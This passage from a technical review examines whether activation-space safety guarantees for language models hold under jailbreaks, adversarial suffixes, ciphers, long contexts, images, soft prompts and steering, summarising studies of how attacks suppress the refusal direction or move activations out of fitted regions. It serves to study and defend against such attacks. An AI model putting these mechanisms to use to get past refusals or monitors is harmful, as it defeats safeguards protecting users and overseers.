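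Because subspaces and boxes are convex, an abrupt change of this kind can occur inside a fitted region, while points just outside it may lie on a plateau where little changes.

Janiak and colleagues did not see these plateaus in Gemma, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found them in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. They rotated an activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, then measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved. A rotation by θ moves an activation by 2 sin(θ/2) times its length, so a 30° rotation moves it by about half its length. In one example, a 30° rotation towards a direction representing poverty made Gemma continue a neutral sentence with a fluent, coherent story about a man too poor to buy food.

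Small rotations had almost no effect, and the angle at which the effect became large depended on the direction. Directions that separate two concepts, such as male and female, had more effect than mixtures of two such directions. An exponent p describes this difference. It is 2 if a mixture is as effective as its components and larger if the mixture is less effective. The median was 2.3 for concept directions and about 2.0 for random ones. If two directions are equally sensitive, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture of them needs a push only about 5% larger to have the same effect, so the difference is consistent but small. The sensitivity of individual directions varied far more, by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure.

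Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the model corrects small errors in its activations while still responding to meaningful changes. They also say that later layers may simply return activations to a data manifold after a small push.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested artificial activations that may lie much further from any real one. They drew some of these from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Even so, real activations usually grew moderately longer from layer to layer, while the artificial ones often shrank. At the layer where growth best separated the two kinds, the real activation had the higher growth score in 96.5% of random real-artificial pairs for Qwen 3 8B, 98.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 99.7% for OLMo 3 7B.

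Principal component analysis fits a subspace using only the mean and covariance of the activations. The artificial activations have as little variance in the discarded directions as real ones do, so a test based on distance from the subspace would accept most of them, even though the network processes them in a measurably unusual way.

As the artificial activations passed through further layers, their growth gradually approached that of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers move unusual activations back towards regions occupied by activations from real text. This would explain why models often write coherent text after crude steering, but the layers need not return an activation to the region it came from. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers found one attracting region for refusal and another for compliance. Moving a single token's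 activation into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. Moving it in the opposite direction could presumably make the model comply fluently with a harmful request. A "harmless" change to activations in these experiments is therefore one that left the text coherent or barely moved the output, which is weaker than showing that a safety property held.

### Direction and distance

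In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) present evidence that behaviour does not depend mainly on how far an activation has moved. An engineer therefore may not be able to set a safe distance and ignore anything closer. For a steering vector v, they estimated the matrix of second derivatives of the model's loss with respect to v. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are *sharp* directions, along which the loss curves most. The largest curvature they estimated was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest, depending on the model, task and layer.

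The component of the steering vector along the 15 sharpest directions made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, or about 10% to 22% of its length. When Azizi and colleagues steered with this component alone, next-token probabilities moved the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs across all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. For refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 100% at every layer tested. But 53% is close to chance, and the full steering vector often pointed the wrong way too, so sharpness may not explain every reversal.

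Removing the sharp component hardly changed the steering vector (cosine similarity above 0.974), but the new vector worked better in all 25 tests of open-ended writing. The two vectors would look nearly identical in a check based on distance alone.

Another way to measure the effect of a push is to ask how long it stays proportional to the push. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, expands the loss along a steering direction as

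L(α) ≈ L(0) + gα + ½hα² + ⅙tα³,

where α is the multiplier of the direction and g, h and t are the first three derivatives. The linear term dominates as long as the other two are small beside it. The post sets a tolerance τ and solves

½|h|α + ⅙|t|α² = τ|g|

for the largest acceptable α. With g = 1, h = 4, t = 6 and a tolerance of one half, the answer is about 0.22. At a multiplier of 1, which is common in steering experiments, the quadratic term alone would be twice the linear one.

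The post tests this on eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. At a multiplier of 1, the measured effect was no longer close to linear on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method. The predicted limits correlated with the measured ones at 0.49 to 0.80, so the formula is a useful but imprecise guide. The curvature of activation space may contribute to the problem, since the curved steering of Raval and colleagues outperformed straight steering most where distances were most distorted.

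On a benchmark for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, steering worked better outside the linear range than inside it. The standard method used a push 3 to 54 times the post's limit, depending on the tolerance. It removed the knowledge and kept the model's general ability above the required level. Pushes set by the formula removed less knowledge and damaged general ability too much. The formula is itself a small guarantee, covering only the first terms of an approximation within a stated radius.

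### What this means for a guarantee

Suppose a proof shows that a property holds throughout a region. Let q be the share of inputs whose activations fall outside the region, and let f be the share of those inputs for which the property fails. The overall failure rate is then qf, because inputs inside the region contribute nothing. The proof does not determine f, so it can show only that the overall rate is at most q.

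If 5% of inputs fall outside the region and the property fails for 2% of those, the overall failure rate is 0.1%. An operator who treated every outside input as a failure would overestimate the rate fifty-fold and might turn away many users for no benefit. The plateau experiments give some reason to expect a low f when activations leave the region by a small, undirected amount, but they measured changes in output rather than any guaranteed property.

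An estimate of f from ordinary traffic doesn't apply to an attacker, who chooses the inputs. In the linear model above, steps of the same length changed the output by about 0.01 in a typical random direction and by 1 in the worst direction. An attacker who can reach the worst directions could bring both q and f close to 1.

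## Adversarial suffixes and unfamiliar prompts

Most people who use a language model can change its activations only by sending it text, so whether they can defeat a representation-level guarantee depends on what real tokens can do to activations. Adversarial suffixes, the optimised strings that attackers add to harmful requests, usually look like gibberish. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known method for finding them, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), in 2023, and some suffixes found on small open models also worked on larger proprietary ones. However, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GCG was ineffective on both models studied.

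### Leaving the region or crossing it

There are two accounts of what a successful suffix does. It may push the activation somewhere ordinary prompts never reach, or it may move it from the region where harmful requests usually lie to the region where harmless ones do.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, with harmless prompts within 0.3 of (−1, 0) and harmful prompts within 0.3 of (1, 0). One suffix moves a harmful request from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). This takes the activation out of a region fitted to harmful prompts and into one fitted to harmless prompts, but a region fitted to both kinds contains it before and after. Another suffix moves the same request to (−1, 3), which is outside any region fitted to ordinary prompts.

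A guarantee fitted to harmless prompts, such as AlphaSteer's, therefore covers the activation at (−1, 0). A learned barrier would probably classify this activation as safe, as may have happened with BarrierSteer under the adaptive attack on Gemma. In both cases the attack succeeds without violating any theorem's assumptions.

The first coordinate is −1 after either suffix, so distinguishing the two accounts also requires measuring how far the activation has moved in other directions.

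### The refusal direction under a suffix

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a refusal direction for each of 13 open chat models. Removing it from the activations made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They then tested one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, running 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction.

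The similarity was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level measured for 128 harmless instructions. This shows that the model's behaviour failed and its activations moved to the harmless side along one direction. The activations may also have left the region where the safety guarantees hold, but the researchers did not measure how far they moved in other directions.

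They also found a plausible mechanism in the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. At the last token, these heads normally attend mostly to the instruction, but with the adversarial suffix they attended more to the suffix. A head's output is a linear function of a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it can attend to, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose each instruction token would contribute 5 along the refusal direction and each suffix token 0. If the weight on the instruction falls from 80% to 20%, the head's contribution falls from 4 to 1. So the contribution can fall sharply even if every vector in the average is ordinary.

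An adversarial suffix may leave features other than the refusal direction mostly unchanged. Arditi and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Zou and colleagues that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. A suffix could suppress refusal without changing that representation if harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. A safety component that uses the harmfulness direction could then still detect a harmful request that the model no longer refuses.

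Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, extended the measurement to three models and four kinds of attack: GCG suffixes, two methods that use software to rewrite the prompt, and a set of human-written templates. For the prompts on which each attack succeeded, they computed the average shift in activation at the last token of the user's turn. At all but the earliest layers, the shift pointed much more closely towards the harmless side of the refusal direction than towards a random direction.

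A shift in activations can align closely with a direction and still carry them outside the region where the safety guarantees hold. If the shift has cosine similarity c with the direction, a fraction √(1 − c²) of its length is perpendicular to it. A cosine of 0.6, far above chance in thousands of dimensions, leaves 80% of the length perpendicular. Averaging over prompts also cancels any perpendicular movement that differs from prompt to prompt, so an individual activation may have moved further in perpendicular directions than the average indicates.

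Yu and colleagues then reset the component along the refusal direction to its average on the original harmful requests. This greatly reduced the success of all four attacks without visibly degrading the text. They take this as causal evidence that the attacks work by removing the refusal component. However, Arditi and colleagues had made models refuse even harmless requests by adding that component, so restoring it might cause refusals no matter how an attack worked. The experiment does show that the attacks' other effects were rarely enough to get an answer when the refusal component was at its usual level for harmful requests.

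Moving activations too far along the refusal direction can also push them outside the region where the safety guarantees hold. In early experiments, Yu and colleagues set the activations' component along this direction to zero and saw performance drop significantly, perhaps because the resulting activations were off-distribution. They instead used the average component for harmless prompts, because it need not be zero.

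### Distance from ordinary prompts

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* that jailbreaks move a model's activations outside a safety boundary. They collected 32,507 prompts, made up of benign instructions, harmful requests that failed, and successful jailbreaks from seven methods, including GCG. They took the last token's activation at every layer of Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and used multidimensional scaling to draw maps that approximately preserve the distances between activations. The failed harmful requests formed a cluster, and fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations fell inside it. The shift was largest in the low and middle layers.

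In these results, the model's behaviour failed and the jailbreaks left a region, but that region was the one occupied by refused harmful requests. In the middle layers, the jailbreaks lay outside the harmful cluster and closer to benign prompts, which would also happen if they had crossed to the harmless side. Gao and colleagues cite Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), who found that jailbreaks make most models represent a request as less harmful, which is also consistent with the jailbreaks having crossed.

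Where jailbreaks appear to lie relative to benign and harmful prompts depends on sample size. When Gao and colleagues repeated one earlier analysis with its original 60 prompts of each type, the jailbreaks lay close to the benign prompts. With 500 of each type, they lay apart from both benign and harmful prompts, as expected if jailbreaks push activations outside the ordinary region. In another analysis, 100 prompts of each type put most jailbreaks on the benign side of a straight boundary. With 5,000 benign and 5,000 harmful prompts, about half of the jailbreaks overlapped with the harmful ones.

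Gao and colleagues tested whether leaving the harmful cluster causes the failure by moving harmful requests' activations in random directions. Without a shift, the model withstood more than 99% of the requests. At layer 0, this rate dropped sharply at shifts of length 10 to 20, and later layers tolerated larger shifts. This pattern resembles the plateaus around real activations. But a large random shift can also garble a model's output, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model gave usable harmful answers.

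Their defence is a more direct test. It pulls outlying coordinates back towards their average, which acts like a soft box around the activations. This raised the share of jailbreak activations inside the harmful region to 100%. On Vicuna-7B, it raised the share of GCG attacks that the model withstood from 4% to 100%, but the share for AutoDAN, one of the rewriting methods, rose only from 6% to 44%. If the 100% figure for activations includes the AutoDAN prompts, more than half of those prompts succeeded from inside the harmful region, so being in that region was not enough to make the model refuse.

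*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) ranks benign and malicious reference prompts by how close their activations are to a test prompt's at each layer. AutoDAN prompts were closer to malicious prompts in the shallow layers and moved towards benign ones in the deeper layers. This supports the idea that jailbreaks cross from the harmful region into the benign one, although it conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that they leave the harmful cluster in the lowest layers. The ranks can't rule out that the activations left both regions, since even a very distant activation has a nearest neighbour. The sequence of ranks across layers separated jailbreaks from benign prompts, so a prompt's activations can look ordinary at each layer but follow an unusual path through the network.

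A more suitable measure is *Mahalanobis distance*, which counts distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between coordinates. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a shift of 5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to four open models. They reduced activations at eight selected layers to 64 principal components, averaged them over three tokens, and fitted one distribution to 8,000 benign instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones.

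At the end of the prompt, jailbreak activations often overlapped the benign region, then drifted towards the malicious region as the model wrote its harmful answer. In these cases, the model's behaviour failed before its activations left the benign region. The drift happened almost at once in Vicuna-7B, while Llama-2-7B's score stayed high for more than 37 tokens. A guarantee fitted to the last prompt token might therefore cover a jailbreak's activation there but stop applying as the answer continues.

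The initial overlap is weaker evidence for a crossing than it seems. The analysis ignores movement in all but 64 of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions, and even movement in those 64 can be hard to detect. If activations are roughly bell-shaped, an ordinary activation lies about √64 = 8 from the centre in Mahalanobis distance. Moving it four standard deviations along one direction raises this to about √(64 + 16) ≈ 8.9, and nearly one in ten ordinary activations lies at least that far out. *TrajGuard* also includes a plot for Llama-2-7B in which attacks separate clearly from benign samples at intermediate and late layers. Some attacks in the plot appear to lie far from both centres. The amount of overlap therefore depends on the layer and on how one combines the distances.

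*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of prompts leaving the region that ordinary prompts occupy. It fits a mean and covariance to features computed at several layers. Prompts that the researchers had optimised against an earlier defence were well separated, by Mahalanobis distance, from both harmless and harmful ordinary prompts. If they had only crossed from the harmful region to the harmless one, they would not have been far from both. But the measurement covers chosen features rather than the full activation space, and optimisation against a different target could produce a different shift.

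Neither finding requires activations to become much larger. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found broadly similar average magnitudes for benign and jailbreak prompts, especially in LLaMA and Mistral models, with consistent differences at particular places across the layers. Two vectors of equal length can point in very different directions, so activations can leave the region where the safety guarantees hold even if their magnitudes stay similar.

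The choice of harmless prompts also matters. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) compares harmful and harmless prompts by trends in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, inside models such as Llama-3.1-8B. The two groups separated less well when the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench, where many sound suspicious, than when they were routine requests. The paper doesn't measure activation distance, but the same problem arises when fitting a region to the activations from harmless prompts. If those prompts are all routine requests, unusual harmless prompts appear to fall outside the region. Using more varied prompts makes the region larger, so attacks can fall inside it more easily.

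The evidence is strongest that successful attacks reduce the refusal component. It is less consistent on whether they also move activations outside their ordinary region. An attack can do both, as in the move from (1, 0) to (−1, 3), but an engineer can't assume that a successful attack will produce an activation outside a fitted region.

### Steering when the text changes

Steering vectors come from a sample of prompts, and their effects can change when users write differently. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied steering that makes models less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. They tested five methods on four models and included harmful requests in the training data so that the models would keep refusing them. They put 25 jailbreak texts collected from the internet in front of 100 harmful requests. The table gives the share of safe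 responses before steering and the range of changes, in percentage points, across the five methods.

| Model | Plain harmful requests, before | Change with steering | With jailbreak text, before | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

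All five of these methods lowered safety on every model when prompts included jailbreak text, although the smallest drop, on Qwen, was not statistically significant. Most of them would have appeared safe in tests that used only plain harmful requests.

To look for an explanation, Goyal and Daumé examined the last token's activations at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. In a plot of the first two principal components, harmful requests with jailbreak text lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. Steering that increases compliance for activations near the harmless requests would then also affect the disguised ones. The result shows a behavioural failure together with an apparent crossing. It can't rule out an exit, because a two-dimensional plot doesn't show movement perpendicular to it.

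One of the five methods, partial orthogonalization, shows that a guarantee can hold for every activation and still not protect behaviour. It finds a direction c for genuine refusal and a unit steering vector v perpendicular to c, then removes the component along v:

h′ = h − (v · h)v.

Since c · v = 0, we get c · h′ = c · h for every h, whatever region it lies in. The method therefore preserves the refusal component exactly at the layer where it acts, for both jailbroken and plain prompts. Safety on prompts with jailbreak text still fell by 25 points on Llama-3.1-8B and by 9 to 12 points on the other models. The preserved component evidently did not capture everything the models used to refuse these requests.

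The problem extends beyond refusals. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to follow information in the prompt when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models did so more often, but they also became more likely to use irrelevant or misleading information. This is another case where behaviour failed when the text changed, but nobody measured whether the activations had left the region where the safety guarantees hold.

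Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, made much smaller changes to the text. They steered five models, with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, towards six personas, such as conscientiousness, and tested them on yes-or-no questions. The steering vectors came from mean differences, principal component analysis, a linear probe (ITI), and a learned barrier function (ODESteer). Three attack programs replaced words with synonyms, altered characters, or filled masked positions with other words, searching for changes that made the steered model's target answer less likely while keeping the question's meaning similar.

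On average, the probability of the target answer fell to between 0.14 and 0.28 in the main results. A successful search had to produce a low value, because the programs stopped searching only once the probability was below 0.3. Such a search can also succeed by changing the model's own answer without weakening the steering.

A better measure compares the model with and without steering on the same reworded question. The table shows how often steering still made the target answer more likely, and how often its effect was weaker than on the original wording.

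| Model | Method | Persona | Steering helps, original | Steering helps, reworded | Weaker effect after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | mean difference | conscientiousness | 97% | 52% | 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | principal components | self-improvement | 74% | 10% | 85% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | linear probe | self-improvement | 75% | 36% | 55% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | principal components | self-improvement | 50% | 50% | 67% |

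The largest drop was 64 percentage points, to 10%, for Qwen3-14B. In several other cases the rate stayed at about 50%. Le and Le suggest that it had no room to fall because steering was already no better than chance, but the rate for Qwen3-14B fell well below 50%. They also conclude that rewording weakens steering on nearly every question. This fits many of the results for the smaller models, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B steering was weaker for only 50% to 70% of questions, and the expected figure would be about 50% if rewording had no systematic effect.

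Rewording the sample used to fit the vectors also changed which layer an automated method chose as the best one to steer. The choice moved by up to 20 positions on average across the three attacks (the abstract gives 17). Fitting to reworded questions made mean differences and principal components work somewhat better on new reworded questions, mainly in the larger models, but hardly improved the learned barrier function. All of these results concern behaviour. Le and Le did not measure how far the reworded questions' activations were from the fitting sample, so their results don't show whether the activations left any region.

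### Ciphers, languages, long contexts and images

Prompts can also be unfamiliar without any optimisation. ArtPrompt, for example, follows fixed rules to hide words by drawing them with text characters. It is one of seven methods that Gao and colleagues analysed, and they report that the methods consistently shifted activations out of the harmful cluster. This kind of encoding therefore appears both to move the model's activations out of that cluster and to make its safety behaviour fail.

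For ciphers, the evidence about behaviour is clearer than the evidence about activations. With AlphaSteer, Llama still answered many coded requests that a plain refusal vector would have blocked. *TrajGuard*, which monitors activations as the model writes and asks a language model to judge suspicious answers, also did worst on ciphers among 12 attacks on Qwen3-32B. About 18% of the coded requests succeeded, compared with about 6% of requests in other languages and an average of about 5% across all attacks. (The appendix prints these figures as 0.18%, 0.06% and 0.05%, but the paper's other results suggest that they are proportions.) Liu and colleagues suggest that large models can process long, convoluted inputs for some time before the activations begin to look malicious. None of these results measures how far coded or translated prompts move activations at the end of the prompt.

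Even changing a question's format may affect whether a model refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares activations from open and multiple-choice questions by their cosine similarity to the refusal direction. According to its title, asking for a letter suppresses refusal, which is a behavioural failure. The paper measures activations at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. Cosine similarity could show that activations moved along the refusal direction, but not that they moved in some other direction out of the region where the guarantees hold.

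A very long context could weaken refusal in the same way as the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied, by drawing attention away from the request. An attention head gives each token a score s and a weight proportional to eˢ. Suppose a request has 20 tokens with a score of 3, and all other tokens have a score of 0. With 100 other tokens, the request gets about 80% of the attention. With 10,000, it gets about 4%. These numbers are hypothetical, and real heads may give the request a high enough score to compensate. Gao and colleagues studied only single-turn prompts and left long contexts to later work.

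Images raise a more basic problem for a region fitted to text. A vision-language model converts an image into a series of vectors and processes them together with the token embeddings. These vectors need not match any token's embedding, so an image may produce activations that no text prompt can. NullSteer's subspace doesn't rely on text alone, but it still has to cover kinds of image missing from the sample. Zhu and colleagues tested unfamiliar image attacks but measured only attack success, so their results show failures of behaviour, not whether activations left the region. Stutz and colleagues did measure an exit for image classifiers, but from the manifold of pixels rather than a region of activations. A vision-language model could map an image outside that manifold to an activation well inside a fitted region.

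## Soft prompts, steering and states that no text produces

Text prompts can produce only some of a model's possible activations, called the prompt-reachable set. Someone who writes vectors directly into the model, or steers it, can produce activations outside this set, so even a guarantee that covered every possible prompt might not hold.

### Who can supply vectors

To use a soft prompt, the software running the model skips the token embedding lookup and passes in other vectors of the same length. Gradient descent can adjust every number in a soft prompt directly, whereas a search for an adversarial suffix has to try discrete tokens. Lester and colleagues described soft prompts in 2021 as an efficient way to adapt a model to a task, and by 2024 Schwinn and colleagues had used them to attack language models.

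An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient and control over the software to supply the vectors. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) call the attack unrealistic because standard programming interfaces don't offer this access. They studied it on OpenAI's models because it may set an upper limit on an attacker's success.

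Anyone who downloads an open model can give it soft prompts, but they could also delete the safety component, so a guarantee about that component wouldn't constrain them. Soft prompts therefore matter mostly as a stress test and for services that accept vectors from users who don't control the rest of the system. Image uploads are similar because the user indirectly controls the vectors that the model computes from the pixels.

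### How far optimised vectors go

Zaremba and colleagues attacked o1-mini and o1-preview, reasoning models from 2024. Each prompt contained a mathematics problem and a marked passage that the model was instructed to ignore. The researchers placed soft tokens in this passage, optimised them to produce a wrong answer such as 42, and tested them on new problems.

The optimised vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the usual length of an embedding, and a few of them brought the success rate close to 100%. In one transcript, the model correctly worked out that the answer was 259 and wrote that it should ignore the marked passage, but then answered 42.

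Extra length helps a soft token's vector keep its direction as it passes through a transformer, even though the layers usually rescale their input to a standard length. Each layer adds its result to the unscaled residual stream. If the soft token's vector has length 1,000 and a layer adds a vector of length 1, the direction changes by less than 0.1 degrees. Every later layer then receives almost exactly the direction that the attacker chose. Zaremba and colleagues did not test whether this is why the vectors grew.

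They also ran a version that shortened the vectors to the average length of a real embedding every few steps. This made the attack harder to optimise, and letting the model reason for longer reduced its success, but the attack still worked well with enough of these capped tokens. A single capped token's vector was still relatively far from every real embedding, so a limit on length alone would not exclude it.

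*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) measured more precisely how far optimised vectors lie from real ones. The paper's model, Mancelle-3B, receives steering signals through a separate channel that the text cannot overwrite. The attack tries to suppress whatever concept the defender is steering towards by adding four soft tokens to the user's instruction. Each token in Mancelle-3B supplies 15 vectors: the usual input embedding and 14 *value embeddings*, which go directly into the attention calculation at every other layer.

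The input embeddings of 120 optimised soft tokens were unusually far from the centre of the real tokens, although only 0.8% of their coordinates fell outside the range that real tokens cover. Their Mahalanobis distance was about 58, compared with a median of 41 and a maximum of 63 for real tokens. The value embeddings were much further out, with 35.8% to 43.0% of their coordinates outside the real tokens' range and a Mahalanobis distance of 135 to 144, compared with about 40 for a typical real token and 58 for the most distant one.

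The model rescales the input embedding immediately after the lookup, so an attacker gains nothing by making that vector longer, but it adds value embeddings without rescaling them, so their effect can be any size. Castillo and colleagues repeated the attack on 20 concepts with different restrictions on the vectors. The table shows how much of the steering effect remained, as scored by a language model.

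| What the attacker could choose | Steering effect remaining |
|---|---|
| All 15 vectors per token | 29% |
| Only the 14 value embeddings | 25% |
| Only the input embedding | 77% |
| Weighted averages of real tokens | 90% |
| The averages, rounded to real tokens | 99% |

On this model, the attack depends on leaving the range of real tokens. But the open models that Castillo and colleagues used for comparison have no value embeddings, and keeping inputs near real tokens protected some of them much less. When a prompt steered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, unrestricted soft prompts left 45% of the prompt's effect and weighted averages of real tokens left 51%.

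Castillo and colleagues describe soft prompts as an upper bound on attacks through text. This is true of the best possible soft prompt, because real tokens are among the vectors it could use, but not of the soft prompts that a limited search finds. Against the same prompt-steered Qwen model, a search for ordinary text did more damage than the soft prompts, leaving only 26% of the effect. The text search had the advantages that it could use more than four tokens and that it optimised on the same instructions the researchers used for testing. A defence that survives a soft-prompt attack could therefore still fail against text.

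### Moving an attack to another model

An attacker without the target's weights could try to optimise vectors on a different model. Adversarial suffixes sometimes transfer between models, but in 2024 two research groups found that images optimised to jailbreak one vision-language model did not work on others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains this by distinguishing attacks on the input data, which different models share, from attacks on a model's internal representations, which can be arranged differently in each model.

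Two networks can give the same output for every input but respond differently when an attacker changes their activations. For example, one network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its activation. The other rotates this activation by a matrix Q⁻¹ and uses the output weights Qᵀw, which cancel the rotation. If an attacker adds a vector δ to each network's activation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ.

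The best attack of a given length on the first network points along w. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the attack's effect on the second network is on average √(2/(πH)) times as large, or about 0.012 times with 4,096 dimensions, and is equally likely to help or hurt the attacker. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so the calculation explains why transfer can fail but not how often it will.

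Their experiments are mostly consistent with it. They optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors on eight language models, grouped into three sets of models with matching activation widths, and tried each prompt on the other models in its set. The prompts almost always failed on those other models. However, their success also varied widely between repeated runs on the models they were optimised for.

Transfer worked well between 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between two versions' activations for the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently trained models. This exception could matter because many companies build products by fine-tuning open models. If such a product accepted vectors from users, an attacker could optimise them on the original open model.

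### Why steered activations match no prompt

Steering changes activations at a deeper layer, so the input can be ordinary. Mishra and colleagues call the resulting activations *non-surjective* because the map from prompts to activations almost surely does not reach them. A surjective function reaches every point in its target space.

Their proof builds on a result by Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) that language models are almost surely *injective*, meaning that different prompts produce different activations. For two given prompts, the squared distance between the activations is a function h(Θ) of the model's weights Θ. If the network's components are smooth enough, h is *real-analytic*, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, θ₁² + θ₂² − 1 is zero on a circle, and a point drawn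 at random from the plane has probability 0 of landing on it. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations, because random starting weights then almost surely do too. Nikolaou and colleagues also showed that this remains true after any finite number of training steps.

For steering, Mishra and colleagues replace h with

g(Θ, v) = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²,

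where r′ is the activation that a candidate prompt produces, v is the steering vector, and r is what the steered model computes at that position before adding v. If v is random, g cannot be zero everywhere because it reduces to h when v = 0. The probability of an exact match is therefore 0 for any one pair of prompts. Since there are only countably many pairs, the probability that any of them matches is also 0.

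In practice, the steering vector is usually the difference between the mean activations of two groups of prompts. It then depends on the same weights Θ, so this case needs a separate proof. The result can fail if each group contains a single prompt, because the vector is then the activation of prompt A minus that of prompt B, and adding it to B's activation gives exactly A's. The theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each group. It also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position has the same token throughout a group.

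Chat models violate the last condition as stated, because their software puts the same markers at the start and end of every prompt. This is probably harmless, because the part of the proof that uses final tokens still holds if both groups end in the same token, which cancels in the difference.

An adversary could choose a vector v* that, when added at one position, makes the activation there match another prompt's. Mishra and colleagues proved that if the same v* is added at the next position, the activations there almost surely differ. The proof covers only a fixed vector, and someone who can write a different vector at every position could copy another prompt's activations in full.

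All of these theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers store each coordinate with limited precision. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates per activation and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At 16 bits per coordinate, there are 2^65,536 possible activations at a given layer and position, and there are more possible prompts of 3,863 tokens than that. Some of these prompts must therefore share an activation at their last token, so injectivity cannot hold exactly on a real computer. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover rounding. They repeated their experiments on a Llama model compressed to 4 bits per weight and found similar results.

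### Looking for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested three models with up to about a billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They steered each model in two ways, removing refusal on ten harmful requests and adding an "evil" persona on ten ordinary questions.

The researchers first tried to reconstruct a prompt from its activations. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It always recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers instead picked the token with the nearest activation at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths. Given this reconstructed prompt, the model produced its normal,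 unsteered answer. Steering had apparently moved the activations in a direction that no replacement token could reproduce.

This search only considers prompts of the same length, so the researchers also put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing, as it does under steering. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, and the closest match came with no examples. In another test, Llama copied a steered answer word for word when instructed to, but its activations at those words still did not match the steered ones. The same text can therefore come from different activations, and an activation that no prompt reaches may produce an answer that a prompt can also produce.

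The theorem doesn't cover soft prompts, because they can vary continuously. Mishra and colleagues tried to reproduce the steered answers by optimising prefixes of 1 to 15 soft tokens and failed, although a better search might succeed.

They conclude that researchers shouldn't treat successful steering as evidence that a model is vulnerable to text. The best example is a version of Llama-3-8B that its developers had trained to resist changes to its activations. A simple text attack never succeeded against it, while steering succeeded 91% of the time. Against the ordinary Llama-3-8B, the text attack succeeded 93% of the time and steering 99%. These figures count any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so they may include useless answers. Developers still need to measure the two kinds of vulnerability separately, since a model that is vulnerable to steering may or may not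 be vulnerable to text.

### No exact match does not mean no close match

The theorem applies to a steering vector of almost any size, including one too small to affect the model's output. Suppose each activation is a single number and prompts can reach every multiple of 0.001. Adding a random shift to an activation will almost surely produce a value that no prompt can reach, yet that value is never more than 0.0005 from a multiple of 0.001.

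This distance usually matters to an engineer. Suppose she has proved that a harmfulness score stays at least 0.2 below its limit for every activation that a prompt can produce, and that the score changes by at most 4 per unit of distance. Her proof then also covers any steered activation within 0.05 of a reachable one. Mishra and colleagues leave to future work how close steered activations are to reachable ones. They found large distances in their experiments, but measured only to activations from the prompts they tried.

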